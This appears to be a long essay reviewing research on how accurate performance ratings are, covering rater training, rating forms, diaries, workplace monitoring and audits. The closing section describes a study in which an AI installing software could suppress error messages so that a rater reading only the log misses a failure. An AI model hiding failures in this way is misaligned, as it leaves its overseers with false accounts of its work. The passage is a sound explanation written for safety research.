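Most organisations use multi-source feedback to help managers develop, and only occasionally to decide pay or promotion. Smither, London and Reilly reviewed its effects in 2005 and found that the average improvement in performance was small. *Disentangling the meaning of multisource performance rating source and dimension factors* mentions poor measurement as one possible reason for this.

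The variance shares make that reason plausible. The form used in Hoffman and colleagues' larger sample has 115 questions on 16 dimensions. Getting 16 scores from each group looks like detailed advice to a manager, but a low score for decisiveness may mostly reflect the group's general opinion, in which case working on decisiveness would change little. When researchers measure improvement with a second round of ratings, a change of raters between rounds can also hide progress or create the appearance of it.

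Comparing the results with a self-rating is supposed to show managers what they have misjudged. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined 115 samples with 37,752 people and found that self-ratings and supervisors' ratings correlate at only .22, or .34 after correction. In Western samples, employees rated themselves 0.32 standard deviations higher than their supervisors did. If scores follow a bell curve, the average self-rating is higher than about 63% of supervisors' ratings.

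Employees and supervisors disagree about who is better, as well as about how good people are in general. Employees' generosity does not explain the low correlation, because if they all added the same amount to their scores, their order would stay the same.

Employees see more of their own work than anyone else does, because they are present for all of it. If a fuller view were enough, self-ratings would be the most accurate. Few employers would accept that they are, because employees want to think well of themselves and look good to others. But a low correlation between self-ratings and supervisors' ratings doesn't show that the supervisors are right. When an employee claims to have spent the spring fixing problems that nobody else noticed and the supervisor gives a lower rating, the gap may come from the employee's vanity or the supervisor's ignorance. The employer needs some record of the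 work to find out which.

### When the rating has consequences

Averaging works less well when the scores affect pay or promotion. In *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, Salgado and Moscoso (2019) used 224 samples to compare ratings that researchers collected for a study with ratings that organisations collected for administrative decisions. The reliability of overall ratings was .61 for the research ratings and .45 for the administrative ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an employer would need four raters at .45 to match two at .61.

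Speer and colleagues found a smaller gap among direct supervisors, .67 for research and .60 in ordinary use. Neither review assigned organisations to one purpose or the other, so the organisations may have differed in other ways. But the direction of the gap fits earlier studies reported by Salgado and Moscoso, in which administrative ratings were more lenient and showed more halo. Leniency lowers reliability by narrowing the spread of scores. Some supervisors also use ratings to motivate staff or keep relations smooth, and these aims can vary between supervisors.

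Adding more supervisors does not correct a leniency they all share. If they all inflate weak employees' ratings to protect them from a pay cut, the average of more ratings is more reliable but still too high. Peers who compete for the same promotion are tempted to rate each other too low.

Naming the raters probably distorts scores in a similar way. Subordinates take a risk by giving a low score when they know the manager will see who gave it. Programmes that show managers only the average for each group give subordinates some protection, but a manager who gets a poor average from two people can still guess a lot about who gave which score. A group of six protects raters better and produces a more reliable average. The immediate supervisor is often the only rater in that role, so averaging can't conceal their score.

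## Do training, better scales and accountability make ratings more accurate?

An employer that can't find more raters can try to improve the ones it has. For decades this mostly meant rater-error training, in which a trainer defined halo error and leniency (the tendency to rate people too favourably), showed examples and told trainees to avoid them. In a three-day workshop from 1975, trainees also rated people on videotape and were then told which errors they were prone to. Ratings usually showed less halo and leniency after such courses.

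Most researchers assumed that these ratings were also more accurate. According to *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training* (Stamoulis, 1990), only three studies published before 1981 tested this, and none found an improvement. In the first, by Borman, halo fell but the validity of the ratings did not clearly change. The second, Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), found no gain in accuracy. In the third, by Bernardin and Pence (1980), raters who had taken the training were less accurate than those who had not.

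Bernardin and Pence argued that the training teaches raters to give lower scores and vary them more between dimensions, whatever the ratee has done. Suppose a nurse deserves 6 for technical skill, 6 for teamwork and 5 for planning. An untrained rater who gives 6 for everything is wrong by one point on one dimension. A rater taught that similar scores are a sign of halo might give 6, 4 and 3, which looks more discriminating but is wrong by two points on two dimensions.

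Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, assigned 108 people to training on errors, training on accuracy, both or neither. The accuracy training taught them the rating scale and the behaviour to look for. It made ratings more accurate and less lenient, whereas the error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. People who took both courses rated less accurately than people who took only the accuracy training.

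### A frame-of-reference session

Pulakos's accuracy training is close to what psychologists now call frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard by having them practice rating and giving them feedback. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, used a typical session of about 45 minutes. A hospital could run the same session for people who rate nurses such as Kate.

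The trainer hands out the rating form, reads the definition of each dimension aloud, and describes behaviour at different levels of performance. For organisational ability, the trainer might use a nurse who forgets an x-ray as an example of poor performance and one who warns the x-ray department in advance about a delay as an example of good performance.

The trainees then watch a practice tape and rate it. The trainer writes their scores on a board, and the group discusses why one person gave Kate 2 for organisational ability and another gave her 6. The trainer then reveals the experts' target score and explains which behaviour led to it. If the target is 4, the trainee who gave 6 may learn that a gracious apology does not count as organisation, while the one who gave 2 may learn that the hospital regards a single short delay as minor.

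John Bernardin and Ronald Buckley proposed this training in 1981. They wanted trainees to work through examples of outstanding, average and unsatisfactory performance and justify each rating. They meant it for raters whose standards differed from the organisation's, because they thought other raters would learn nothing new. Stamoulis tested this idea by comparing students who had unusual standards with students who had ordinary ones. The training made ratings more accurate, but the students with unusual standards did not improve significantly more than the others. Either the test missed a real difference or the training does something besides correcting unusual standards.

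### How much does it help?

The usual figure for how much frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy comes from a 1994 meta-analysis by David Woehr and Allen Huffcutt. Gorman (2008), in *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness via Performance Schema Accuracy*, reports that they found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, compared with control groups or no training. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average trained rater is more accurate than about 80% of untrained ones. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, included more than four times as many studies and confirmed that the training improves accuracy, though some kinds more than others.

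Borman's differential accuracy was among the measures that improved most. Because this measure is a correlation, the improvement is useful to an employer that wants to rank people, but it is weaker evidence that a score of 5 means what the employer intends.

Data from four experiments at three American universities show in more detail how trained raters differ. The 471 students watched tapes of two managers, one rated below average by experts and the other above average. The table shows the main sources of variation in the students' scores.

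| Source of variation | Trained raters | Untrained raters |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the weaker and the stronger performance | 54.6% | 33.5% |
| Raters' disagreement about the size of that difference | 13.0% | 22.8% |
| Remaining disagreement and random error | 25.9% | 39.3% |

Both groups rated the stronger manager similarly, but the untrained students rated the weaker one higher on five of six scores. Training may therefore help most with recognising poor work, although with only two tapes the result could also depend on something else about these managers, such as their age or looks.

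Calling trained raters more accurate is partly circular. Experts set the true scores, and the training teaches the experts' standard, so trainees who adopt it will come closer to those scores. Gorman found that trained raters' idea of good performance was more like the experts', and that raters whose idea was more like the experts' rated more accurately. An employer wants this if the experts are right about the job, but if they overvalue confident speech, for example, the training will teach raters to overvalue it too.

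### Practice, feedback or content?

Bernardin and Pence also tried an early version of frame-of-reference training. Their trainees discussed the dimensions and examples of good and bad performance for 45 minutes, but did not practise. They rated more accurately than people who had learned about errors, but no more accurately than an untrained group. Later versions that added a practice tape and feedback generally led to more accurate ratings than no training.

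Practice may therefore be what makes frame-of-reference training work, but many studies could not test this because only the frame-of-reference group got to practise. In *Rater training*, McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) used a stricter control group to separate the effects of practice, feedback and content. Making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings strengthened the effect. Teaching the training content made raters agree with one another more but did not make them more accurate than the control group, so an employer could not rely on agreement alone to tell which part of the training improved accuracy.

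An older experiment found the opposite. Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback on the Accuracy*, gave 99 students frame-of-reference training, a version in which an expert also thought aloud, or only basic instructions. Within each group, students rated zero, one or three practice tapes. The next day, everyone rated seven people in role plays on a five-point scale. Untrained students' ratings averaged 0.43 points above the experts' scores, compared with 0.18 after frame-of-reference training and 0.20 after the think-aloud version. The number of practice tapes made no significant difference.

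This is weaker evidence against practice than it looks. A third of the students were in the untrained group and practised without feedback, so the comparison combined practice with and without feedback. Frame-of-reference training also took three and a half hours even without practice tapes, which may have left little for practice to add. McCusker and Hauenstein's design is better suited to the question, but the two results together don't justify cutting the course to practice alone.

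### Better ratings without better memory

In 1992 the psychologists Lorne Sulsky and David Day reported that trained raters gave more accurate ratings but were worse at recognising which behaviours had occurred. This suggests that they did not do better by noticing or remembering more of what the ratee did.

Both results are possible if raters judge as they watch. A trained rater who sees Kate's late x-ray may immediately judge her "slightly below standard for organisation", then remember that judgement but forget the details. The score will be about right. But if a checklist later asks whether Kate failed to check the schedule, the rater may say yes because it fits the judgement, much as Evans's students reported behaviour that fitted the news they had heard.

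Later studies show more clearly that rating and remembering are separate than that training weakens memory. Cesare and Dickinson asked students to mark which behaviours had occurred in each role play, and calculated how well they could tell real behaviours from absent ones. A score of zero on this measure, *d′*, means guessing. Frame-of-reference training improved ratings without affecting recognition, as trained students scored 1.18 and untrained students 1.17. Students who had heard an expert think aloud scored 1.37, but their ratings were no more accurate than those of the other trained group.

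Other findings, on how well trained raters remember behaviour, are mixed. *Frame of reference rater training issues* reports that the training increased the number of behaviours raters recalled but not necessarily the quality of what they recalled. Adding training in observation improved the quality. In Roch and colleagues' meta-analysis, accuracy about behaviour was among the measures that improved most. *Effects of Frame-of-Reference Training and Information Configuration on Memory Organization* (Day and Sulsky, 1995) found that trained students grouped their memories by the person they had watched, but that this grouping was unrelated to how accurately they rated. The safest conclusion is that raters don't need a good memory for behaviour to give an accurate score soon after watching. An employer who asks for examples to support the score has less reason to trust the examples than the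 score.

### When the rater has missed most of the work

In most of these experiments, as in other accuracy studies, every rater sees the whole performance, so the results don't measure how much training helps a supervisor who has seen only a tenth of the year's work.

Suppose 70 of an employee's 100 tasks were good, and a supervisor estimates that share. Suppose too that the supervisor's personal standard typically puts the estimate off by 10 percentage points, and training halves this error to 5. The table combines this error with the errors from the earlier example of limited views by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which assumes the errors are independent. A supervisor who sees ten tasks at random therefore has a typical error of √(13.8² + 10²), or 17.0 points, before training.

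| What the supervisor sees | Error from missed work | Total error before training | Total error after training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tasks | 0 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 50% |
| Ten tasks at random | 13.8 | 17.0 | 14.7 | 14% |
| 80 tasks, with good ones three times as visible | 17.5 | 20.2 | 18.2 | 10% |

A course that halves the error in a laboratory removes a tenth to a seventh of it in this example. The exact fractions depend on the invented figure of 10 points, but training will always remove a smaller share of the error when missed work causes more of it. Training could even make ratings less accurate if supervisors feel more confident afterwards and look for less evidence.

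*The Effect of Ability and Motivation on the Accuracy of Performance Evaluation* reports an experiment in which raters evaluated six recruiting interviewers on tape. Neither the raters' ability nor their motivation significantly affected accuracy. The paper suggests that it may be unrealistic to expect raters to make fine distinctions from small samples of behaviour. Training could still help supervisors who see little of the work if it taught them to recognise what they lack evidence for, but in standard frame-of-reference sessions, trainees practise scoring what they see on tape.

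### Scales with examples

Some of what a trainer explains could go on the rating form. A behaviourally anchored rating scale attaches a description of behaviour to each point, so a 5 for sensitivity might have the description "could be expected to ask what is troubling an upset patient". Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall introduced these scales in 1963, and psychologists spent much of the next two decades comparing them with other formats. The gains looked so small that in 1980 Frank Landy and James Farr called for a moratorium on research into rating formats.

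Hoffman and colleagues argue that the evidence behind this verdict was poor. Most of the studies, like those of error training, judged a format by how much halo and leniency remained in the ratings, and few measured accuracy. The studies could therefore have missed gains in accuracy. However, raters are not always more accurate when they use descriptions of behaviour. Heneman (1984), in *The Effects of Rating Format and Rater Training on Performance Rating Accuracy*, expected raters to judge behaviour more accurately than traits, but found the reverse.

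Hoffman and colleagues designed a simpler form, which they call frame-of-reference scales. For each dimension, it gives a definition, an example of effective behaviour and one of ineffective behaviour, then several statements to rate. Unlike an anchored scale, it does not tie examples to particular scores, because raters tend to treat such examples as requirements. If the example for a 5 involved dealing with an upset patient, a supervisor might refuse to give a 5 to a sensitive nurse who had never dealt with one.

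Supervisors and subordinates rated 131 managers taking an executive business degree on the old form, and 190 managers taking it in later years on the new form. The share of variation due to separate dimensions rose from 19% to 31%, the share due to error fell from 50% to 40%, and the average correlation between dimensions fell from .58 to .40. But these were different managers in different years, and without true scores to compare the ratings with, the lower correlations don't show that the ratings had become more accurate.

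The second study helps to settle this because it had expert scores for comparison. Hoffman and colleagues randomly assigned 151 students to rate two taped managers using the new form, the ordinary form, or the ordinary form with frame-of-reference training. Students with the new form rated more accurately than those with the ordinary form alone, and about as accurately as those with the training. This is useful because a few printed examples cost much less than training every colleague who takes part in multi-source feedback. However, the students had watched both tapes in full, and a better description of teamwork does not help a rater who has never seen the person work in a team.

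Rater training also needs to match the rating form. Stamoulis describes a later study by Pulakos in which raters trained to evaluate performance did better on an evaluation task, and raters trained to observe behaviour did better on an observation task. Teaching supervisors to judge quality may therefore do little to improve their ratings on a form that asks how often something happened.

### Letting raters leave a gap

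Adding a "not observed" option is the only change to a rating form that deals directly with work the rater didn't see. The option has to be separate from the scale, unlike "never observed" on the British manufacturer's form, which counted as the lowest score.

The "not observed" option prevents raters from inventing a score, but the employer still has to decide how to treat the blank. Suppose a rater gives an engineer 6 for technical quality and 6 for planning, and ticks "not observed" for teamwork. If the software averages the remaining scores, the engineer gets 6 overall. This assumes that the unseen teamwork is as good as the rest, which reintroduces the halo error the rater avoided. If employees average 4 on each scale and what the rater saw correlates only .30 with teamwork, the best guess for teamwork is 4 + .30 × 2, or 4.6, and the overall score is 5.5.

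Raters may also tick the box to politely avoid giving a low score, or to save effort. Direct evidence from appraisals is scarce, but survey researchers led by Jon Krosnick tested a similar option, "no opinion", in nine experiments published in 2002. People chose it more often late in a questionnaire and when they were making little effort, and leaving it out did not make the answers worse. Supervisors who lack evidence differ from survey respondents who lack an opinion, though, because they can often say whether they were present for the work.

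The blanks may be the most useful result of letting raters skip items. If three raters all leave teamwork blank, the employer learns that it needs to ask someone else. If they had been forced to answer, they might have given 5, 5 and 6, and the employer would have taken their agreement as a sign that the ratings were accurate.

### Raters who know the right score

Training and better forms are designed on the assumption that raters want to be accurate. In 1987 the management researchers Clinton Longenecker, Henry Sims and Dennis Gioia published interviews with 60 executives, many of whom described giving scores they did not believe. They raised scores to keep an employee motivated, to avoid a confrontation or to keep a damaging record out of someone's file. Less often, they lowered scores to shock an employee into working harder or encourage them to leave.

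These managers did not lack knowledge, so more training would not have changed what they wrote. Most of their reasons favour high scores, as do the usual incentives. A high score pleases the employee and makes the supervisor's team look good, and few organisations reward accuracy or punish inflation. In a 1997 meta-analysis, I. M. Jawahar and Charles Williams found that ratings for administrative purposes, such as pay and promotion, were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or employee development.

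Not all leniency is deliberate, however. The untrained students who overrated the weaker manager had never met that manager and had nothing to gain from being kind. Training, or at least the practice tape that came with it, lowered the scores they gave. Some inflated ratings in workplaces may come from supervisors who don't recognise poor work, and they would benefit from the same training.

An employer could test whether supervisors are withholding criticism by asking them for a second, confidential rating with no consequences. If the confidential scores are much lower than the official ones, supervisors probably know more than they are willing to write. If both are equally high, either the employees are good or the supervisors can't tell that they aren't. The comparison works only if supervisors believe the promise of confidentiality, and they may put less thought into scores that have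 no consequences.

### Having to justify a rating

Employers can also make raters accountable, usually by requiring them to explain their scores to someone. Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability*, tested this with 247 students, who worked through a manager's paperwork and watched a videotaped simulation in two sessions over two weeks. Those who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter rated more accurately. But students gave higher ratings when the experimenters had told them that earlier ratings were too low, so the raters also responded to what they thought their audience wanted.

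The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found a similar pattern in the 1980s. People who have to justify an opinion to someone whose views they don't know tend to think more carefully. If they know the other person's views, they tend to shift their opinion towards those views, as Prendergast's analyst does.

Whether accountability adds information depends partly on when the rater learns about it. A head nurse who knows in January that she will have to explain Kate's rating in December can arrange to watch more shifts and take notes. If she first hears about it in December, she can think harder about what she remembers, but she can't watch the shifts she missed. She may look for a score that is easy to defend, such as last year's or one that matches the most visible result.

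Ratings also depend on who the rater has to explain them to. The head nurse has a reason to be generous if she must explain the score to Kate, and a reason to be harsh if she must explain it to a director who complains about inflated ratings. Neither of them has seen the night shifts. A reviewer who asks "what did you see?" before knowing the score is more likely to make it accurate than one who asks why it is so high.

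### Calibration meetings

In a calibration meeting, managers compare the scores they plan to give and adjust them before the scores become final. The new OPM rules for US federal agencies involve a similar comparison across work units. Employers hope to prevent a team whose manager rates generously from getting larger bonuses than another team gets for the same work.

Suppose Kate's head nurse has watched her on 40 shifts and plans to give her 5. At the meeting, two other managers who know only the story of the late x-ray argue for 3, and the group settles on the average, 3.7, discarding good evidence in order to agree. Suppose instead that a second head nurse supervised Kate for 40 shifts on another ward, where she struggled, and argues for 3. Their average of 4 is a better rating for the whole year than either could have given alone. In both cases the managers leave with a single score,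 and the personnel department can't tell from it whether they pooled evidence or gave in.

Company records can show how much scores changed in such meetings, but not whether they became more accurate. In the experiment by Shore and colleagues, invented scores from co-workers swayed the raters, which gives some reason for concern. Managers in a meeting also face colleagues who may outrank them or want a favour returned when their own staff are discussed.

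Managers also use these meetings to bring team averages into line. If one team averages 5.5 and another 4.5 only because the first manager is lenient and the second severe, moving both averages to 5 removes half a point of error from every score. If the first team really is one point better, the same adjustment adds half a point of error to every score. The averages are the same in both cases, so the managers all need to examine evidence from the work itself, such as a few comparable pieces from each team.

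Managers could borrow a procedure that researchers use to set true scores for taped performances. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiment, three experts rated each tape alone before meeting to agree on a score, so their first opinions were independent. Managers could also write down what they had each seen, which would help the group give more weight to observations from 40 shifts than to one story. The experts had the advantage that all three had watched the entire tape, so one of them could remind the others of something they had overlooked. If none of the managers has seen Kate's night shifts, they can discuss her without learning how she works at night.

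## Do written records and electronic monitoring make up for missed work?

By December, Kate's head nurse has forgotten much of what she watched in March, and she never saw the night shifts at all. A diary might help her remember what she saw, but she needs other evidence for the night shifts, such as records from monitoring software, figures on results, or an inspection of the work afterwards.

### Notes made during the year

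John Bernardin and C. S. Walter published an early test of diaries in 1977, using students who rated their instructors. One group took a course on rating errors and kept a diary of what the instructor did during the term. Their ratings showed less halo and leniency than other students' ratings and agreed more with one another. However, the course alone could account for these differences, and less halo does not necessarily mean more accuracy.

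In 1989 Angelo DeNisi, Tina Robbins and Thomas Cafferty found that raters recalled performance better and rated it more accurately when their diaries were arranged by person rather than by task. This is probably because an appraisal form covers one person at a time. If all of Kate's incidents are on one page, the head nurse can weigh Kate's good days against her bad ones. If the notes are filed by task, under "x-rays" and "blood pressure readings", she has to pick out Kate's incidents from entries about the whole ward.

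DeNisi and Lawrence Peters tested the idea in workplaces in 1996, in two field experiments. Supervisors kept structured diaries in one and did a structured recall exercise before rating in the other. These supervisors remembered more about their employees' performance than control groups did. They also gave lower scores and distinguished more between employees and between aspects of each employee's work. There were no true scores to compare the ratings with, so nobody can say whether they were more accurate.

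Diaries don't always lower ratings. In *The Effect of Diary-Keeping on Performance Appraisal Rating Levels* (1996), a thesis in which 72 students rated a professor chosen for his reputation as an excellent teacher, the students who kept daily diaries gave the highest ratings. If he deserved the reputation, their ratings may have been the most accurate, but the experiment covered only one professor and had no independent measure of his performance.

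### How notes preserve a first impression

A supervisor can't write everything down, and the psychologist William Balzer reported in 1986 that first impressions bias what raters record. Suppose the head nurse decided in January that Kate was scattered, and has since seen 20 notable incidents involving her, 12 good and 8 bad. She writes down three-quarters of the incidents that fit her view and a quarter of those that don't.

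| First impression | Good incidents noted | Bad incidents noted | Share of notes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 3 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 33% |
| Capable | 9 of 12 | 2 of 8 | 82% |

Every entry in either diary is true. But when the head nurse rereads hers in December, she finds nine dated incidents, mostly bad, and takes them as confirming what she thought in January. Without the diary, she might have doubted her memory. Writing at a fixed time, such as the end of every fourth shift, would leave less room for her existing opinion to influence what she records than writing whenever something seems worth noting.

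The students in the diary thesis had to record one positive and one negative teaching behaviour each day. This rule makes raters look for evidence against their impression, but it also makes half the entries negative however good the teacher is. A supervisor using such a diary should therefore consider what the incidents describe rather than count them.

Raters who kept no notes can try to recall specific incidents before they give a score. Baltes (1996), in *Removing performance cue effects in evaluative ratings*, found that free recall, or simply asking raters to remember what they saw, did not remove the performance-cue bias, in which good or bad news sways a rating. Raters who had heard good news recalled more good behaviour, so the exercise reinforced what they already expected.

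Structured free recall asks raters to recall both good and bad behaviour. Baltes and Parker (2000), in *Reducing the Effects of Performance Expectations on Behavioral Ratings*, found that this reduced the influence of expectations. Baltes, Bauer and Frensch (2007), in *Does a structured free recall intervention reduce the effect of stereotypes*, tested it on racial bias. Raters who endorsed a negative stereotype of Black men as managers rated Black men lower without the exercise, but the difference disappeared with it. Business Psychology, a website for managers, recommends a similar exercise, based on DeNisi and Peters's work, in which raters spend 15 minutes writing down descriptive incidents of both kinds. The exercise is short enough to try with any appraisal, but raters can only recall what they saw.

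### Does monitoring improve the work?

Electronic performance monitoring uses technology to observe, record and analyse what employees do. It can cover a night shift as easily as a day shift, and employers often expect it to raise performance too. Two meta-analyses tested whether it does. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) drew on 73 samples, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) drew on 70. The table gives the average correlation between monitoring and each outcome.

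| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | .05 | −.01 |
| Stress | .19 | .11 |
| Job satisfaction | −.02 | −.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting resources | – | .09 |

Neither performance figure is distinguishable from zero. Ravid and colleagues did find a small positive correlation (.11) between monitoring and performance on core tasks. But Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that their larger 2022 analysis, of more than 23,000 people, found no correlation between monitoring and performance. The link with stress is more consistent. If half of a group is monitored, a correlation of .19 means that half is about 0.4 standard deviations more stressed than the other.

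The purpose of monitoring may matter. In the 2020 analysis, the correlation between monitoring and task performance was .20 when the stated purpose was administration or safety, .08 when it was to appraise people or otherwise hold them to account, and −.05 when employers gave no purpose. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Many of the experiments were also very unlike real jobs. In one cited by Siegel and colleagues, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes.

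König (2024) suggests in *Electronic Monitoring at Work* that an average effect near zero could also hide strong reactions in opposite directions. Liu, Zhou and Nian, in the journal *Human Resource Management*, tested this idea with an experiment, a survey of 224 employees, and a ten-day study in which 96 people supplied 612 daily reports. Monitoring made people feel treated as objects. Some became hostile and performed worse, while others tackled the problem and performed better. If so, monitoring could change how employees rank against each other even where average performance stays the same.

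Other recent studies look at how people feel about being monitored. Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), surveyed blue-collar workers in 29 German organisations and found that more monitoring went with more stress. The link was not detectably weaker when monitoring had a helpful purpose or when workers had a say in decisions. Wolff, Niessen and colleagues, in a study summarised by their university, FAU, in *Article published* (2025), gave 886 people descriptions of monitoring systems. People reported more anxiety about evaluation and a greater invasion of privacy when managers could see the data. Employers can't use the data in an appraisal unless someone who rates the employee sees it, so they can't easily avoid these reactions.

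All of this research concerns how monitoring affects employees, but an employer that wants better appraisals needs to know how it affects ratings. The lack of an effect on performance is partly good news for appraisal. König told Scientific American that workers may improve briefly under monitoring but soon return to their routines. Months of recordings may therefore show typical performance better than a supervisor's five-minute visit does.

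### What the software counts

Monitoring software is good at counting events that leave a digital trace, such as calls, keystrokes and deliveries. It keeps records of events from months ago and applies the same rule to everyone. But these events are often only a rough substitute for the work. Ravid and colleagues mention hospitals that track nurses' hygiene with electronic sanitiser dispensers. A dispenser can count how often a nurse cleans her hands, but the count alone doesn't show whether she did it before touching a patient. In 2026, Burger King announced a chatbot that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you, but cashiers can use those words and still be rude.

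Employees can also generate activity data without working. Scientific American describes people who tap a key now and then while reading a book at lunch. Ravid advises in the article that managers still need to talk with employees to make sense of the data. The ward's log might show that Kate's patient reached x-ray 20 minutes late, but the head nurse would have to ask why.

Electronic monitoring can worsen the parts of a job it doesn't record, as American trucking shows. From December 2017, the US government required nearly all large trucks to carry devices that log drivers' hours, because tired drivers have accidents. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller analysed four million roadside inspections, using eight large carriers that already had the devices as a comparison group. The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*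 reports that carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the limits on hours, but 26% more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall. Drivers had apparently hurried to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

An analyst interviewed in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* disputes the part about speeding. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began with the eight months after, and found that speeding violations fell dramatically across the industry. He credits systems that record speed and can send it to the office, which many carriers installed alongside the required devices. His comparison has no control group, but if he is right, drivers slowed down when their carriers could see their speed.

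Monitoring may help more when it feeds into frequent assessments. *The Invisible Eye* reports a call-centre study in which employees had better call-quality scores when less time passed between assessments. Quality scores are closer to the purpose of the job than a count of calls, but someone has to decide what a good call is.

### When results mislead

An employer could judge results such as sales, output or errors instead of behaviour. If results and ratings both measured performance well, they would agree closely. In 1995 William Bommer and colleagues combined studies that had both and found a corrected correlation of only .39, which means ratings and results share about 15% of their variation. The earlier average of .27, from the National Research Council's review, had a 90% interval from −.07 to .61, so in some jobs the two may be almost unrelated.

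When results and supervisors' ratings disagree, the supervisors may still be right, because luck alone can reverse the order of two employees' results. Suppose one technician's repairs fail 10% of the time and another's 15%, and each does 20 repairs. The better technician will have more failures in 23% of such comparisons, and the same number in another 17%. The problem shrinks with hundreds of repairs, but many jobs produce only a few important results a year.

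Colleagues and circumstances affect results too, and more data doesn't average out their effects if they always favour the same person. A nurse on a ward with sicker patients will see worse recoveries every year. The National Research Council warns that outcomes are the measures of a manager's work most affected by conditions outside the manager's control. It also describes a test the US military used to select bombardiers in the Second World War. High scorers did well in training, but their scores were unrelated to whether they hit their targets in combat. The test may have measured the wrong skill, or hits may have depended so much on weather and enemy fire that no test of skill could predict them.

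### Which evidence deserves weight?

Holmstrom gave a general answer in 1979, now known as the informativeness principle. If an employer can't see an employee's effort, *a*, but can see a result, *x*, then a further signal, *y*, should get some weight if it provides information about *a* that *x* does not. More exactly, *y* has value unless its probability distribution, given *x*, is the same at every level of effort. A noisy signal can therefore be useful, though it should usually get less weight than a precise one.

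A supervisor's opinion based only on sales figures adds nothing if the employer already has those figures. But sales in other regions can help the employer separate an employee's effort from luck, even though the employee had no influence on them.

Suppose a salesperson's result, measured from the expected level, is the sum of effort, national demand and individual luck. Demand has a variance of 4 and luck a variance of 1, so the result typically differs from effort by √5, or about 2.2 points. The average result in other regions reflects the same demand, plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The best correction is to subtract 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, of that average from the salesperson's result, which cuts the typical error to about 1.3 points. A salesperson who finishes 3 points above expectation when other regions also average 3 points above it gets credit for 0.6 points.

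This also changes how to interpret the weak correlation between ratings and results. If the two correlated perfectly, the employer could discard one. Since they don't, each may contain information about the work that the other lacks, such as a supervisor's knowledge that a colleague rescued a sale. But the correlation would also be weak if one measure were mostly noise, and the employer needs some idea of which explanation is right to weight the two correctly. Holmstrom's model also includes only one kind of effort. In a job with several tasks, even an informative measure of one task can do harm if it draws effort away from the others.

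### Inspecting a few pieces at random

An employer that can't inspect all the work can thoroughly inspect a random sample of it. Employees finish each piece before learning whether anyone will check it, so they can't prepare for an inspection.

Suppose an engineer is tempted to skip testing a module, which would take two hours, and the employer audits 5% of modules. If an audit finds an untested module, the engineer must test it after all and also loses a bonus worth 50 hours' pay. Skipping the test saves two hours but has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 52, or 2.6 hours, so an engineer who cares only about the pay will do the testing. If a full audit of one module takes four hours, auditing five modules out of 100 takes the employer 20 hours, instead of 400 to audit them all.

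The example depends on the audit finding the fault. If it finds the fault only 60% of the time, the engineer can expect to lose only 1.6 hours by skipping, and is better off doing so. The employer would then have to audit at least 6.4% of modules or raise the penalty. Heavier penalties are cheaper than more audits, but they are worse for an honest engineer whom an auditor wrongly accuses.

Random audits also give the employer a fair sample. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, ten picked at random are better evidence than 80 seen from a lopsided view. Their typical error is 13.8 points, compared with 17.5 for the larger group. Small random samples are less reliable for finding rare faults. If ten of 100 modules are untested, five random audits have only a 42% chance of including an untested one.

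In a 2007 study, the economist Benjamin Olken tested audits in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the villages had really spent on materials. In villages that faced the usual 4% chance of a government audit, more than a quarter of the spending was missing. Telling villages in advance that auditors would certainly come cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. Audits can deter hidden faults, but a small risk of inspection isn't enough when the likely penalty is small compared with the gain.

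In 2002, Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied telephone fundraisers who could earn more by falsely claiming that people had agreed to donate. Their company phoned some of those people back to check. When the researchers varied how much of the cheating the company appeared to detect, a significant fraction of employees cheated more as the apparent risk fell. Many others did not, and how employees felt the company treated them helped explain the difference. Audits that make employees feel badly treated could therefore lead some to cheat who would otherwise have been honest without monitoring.

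Auditors also need something to inspect. They can rerun an engineer's tests or phone a donor months later. But if Kate calms a frightened patient at three in the morning, there may be nothing left to check by the end of her shift.

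## What happens when an AI system is trained on ratings of partly seen work?

When an AI system installs software, the person who rates the work may see only a log of messages. Anything that left no message is as hard to check as Kate's kindness to a frightened patient at three in the morning. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out mathematically what training on such ratings would produce. In their main example, a system has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. After installing the drivers, it can stop, attempt CUDA in the normal way, which logs any error, or attempt it with a short added command that suppresses error messages.

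The drivers are worth 1 point to the rater and CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt at CUDA subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts another *r* points. The table uses *r* = 1.

| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers installed, CUDA failed | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −5 |
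| CUDA not attempted | Drivers installed | 1 |

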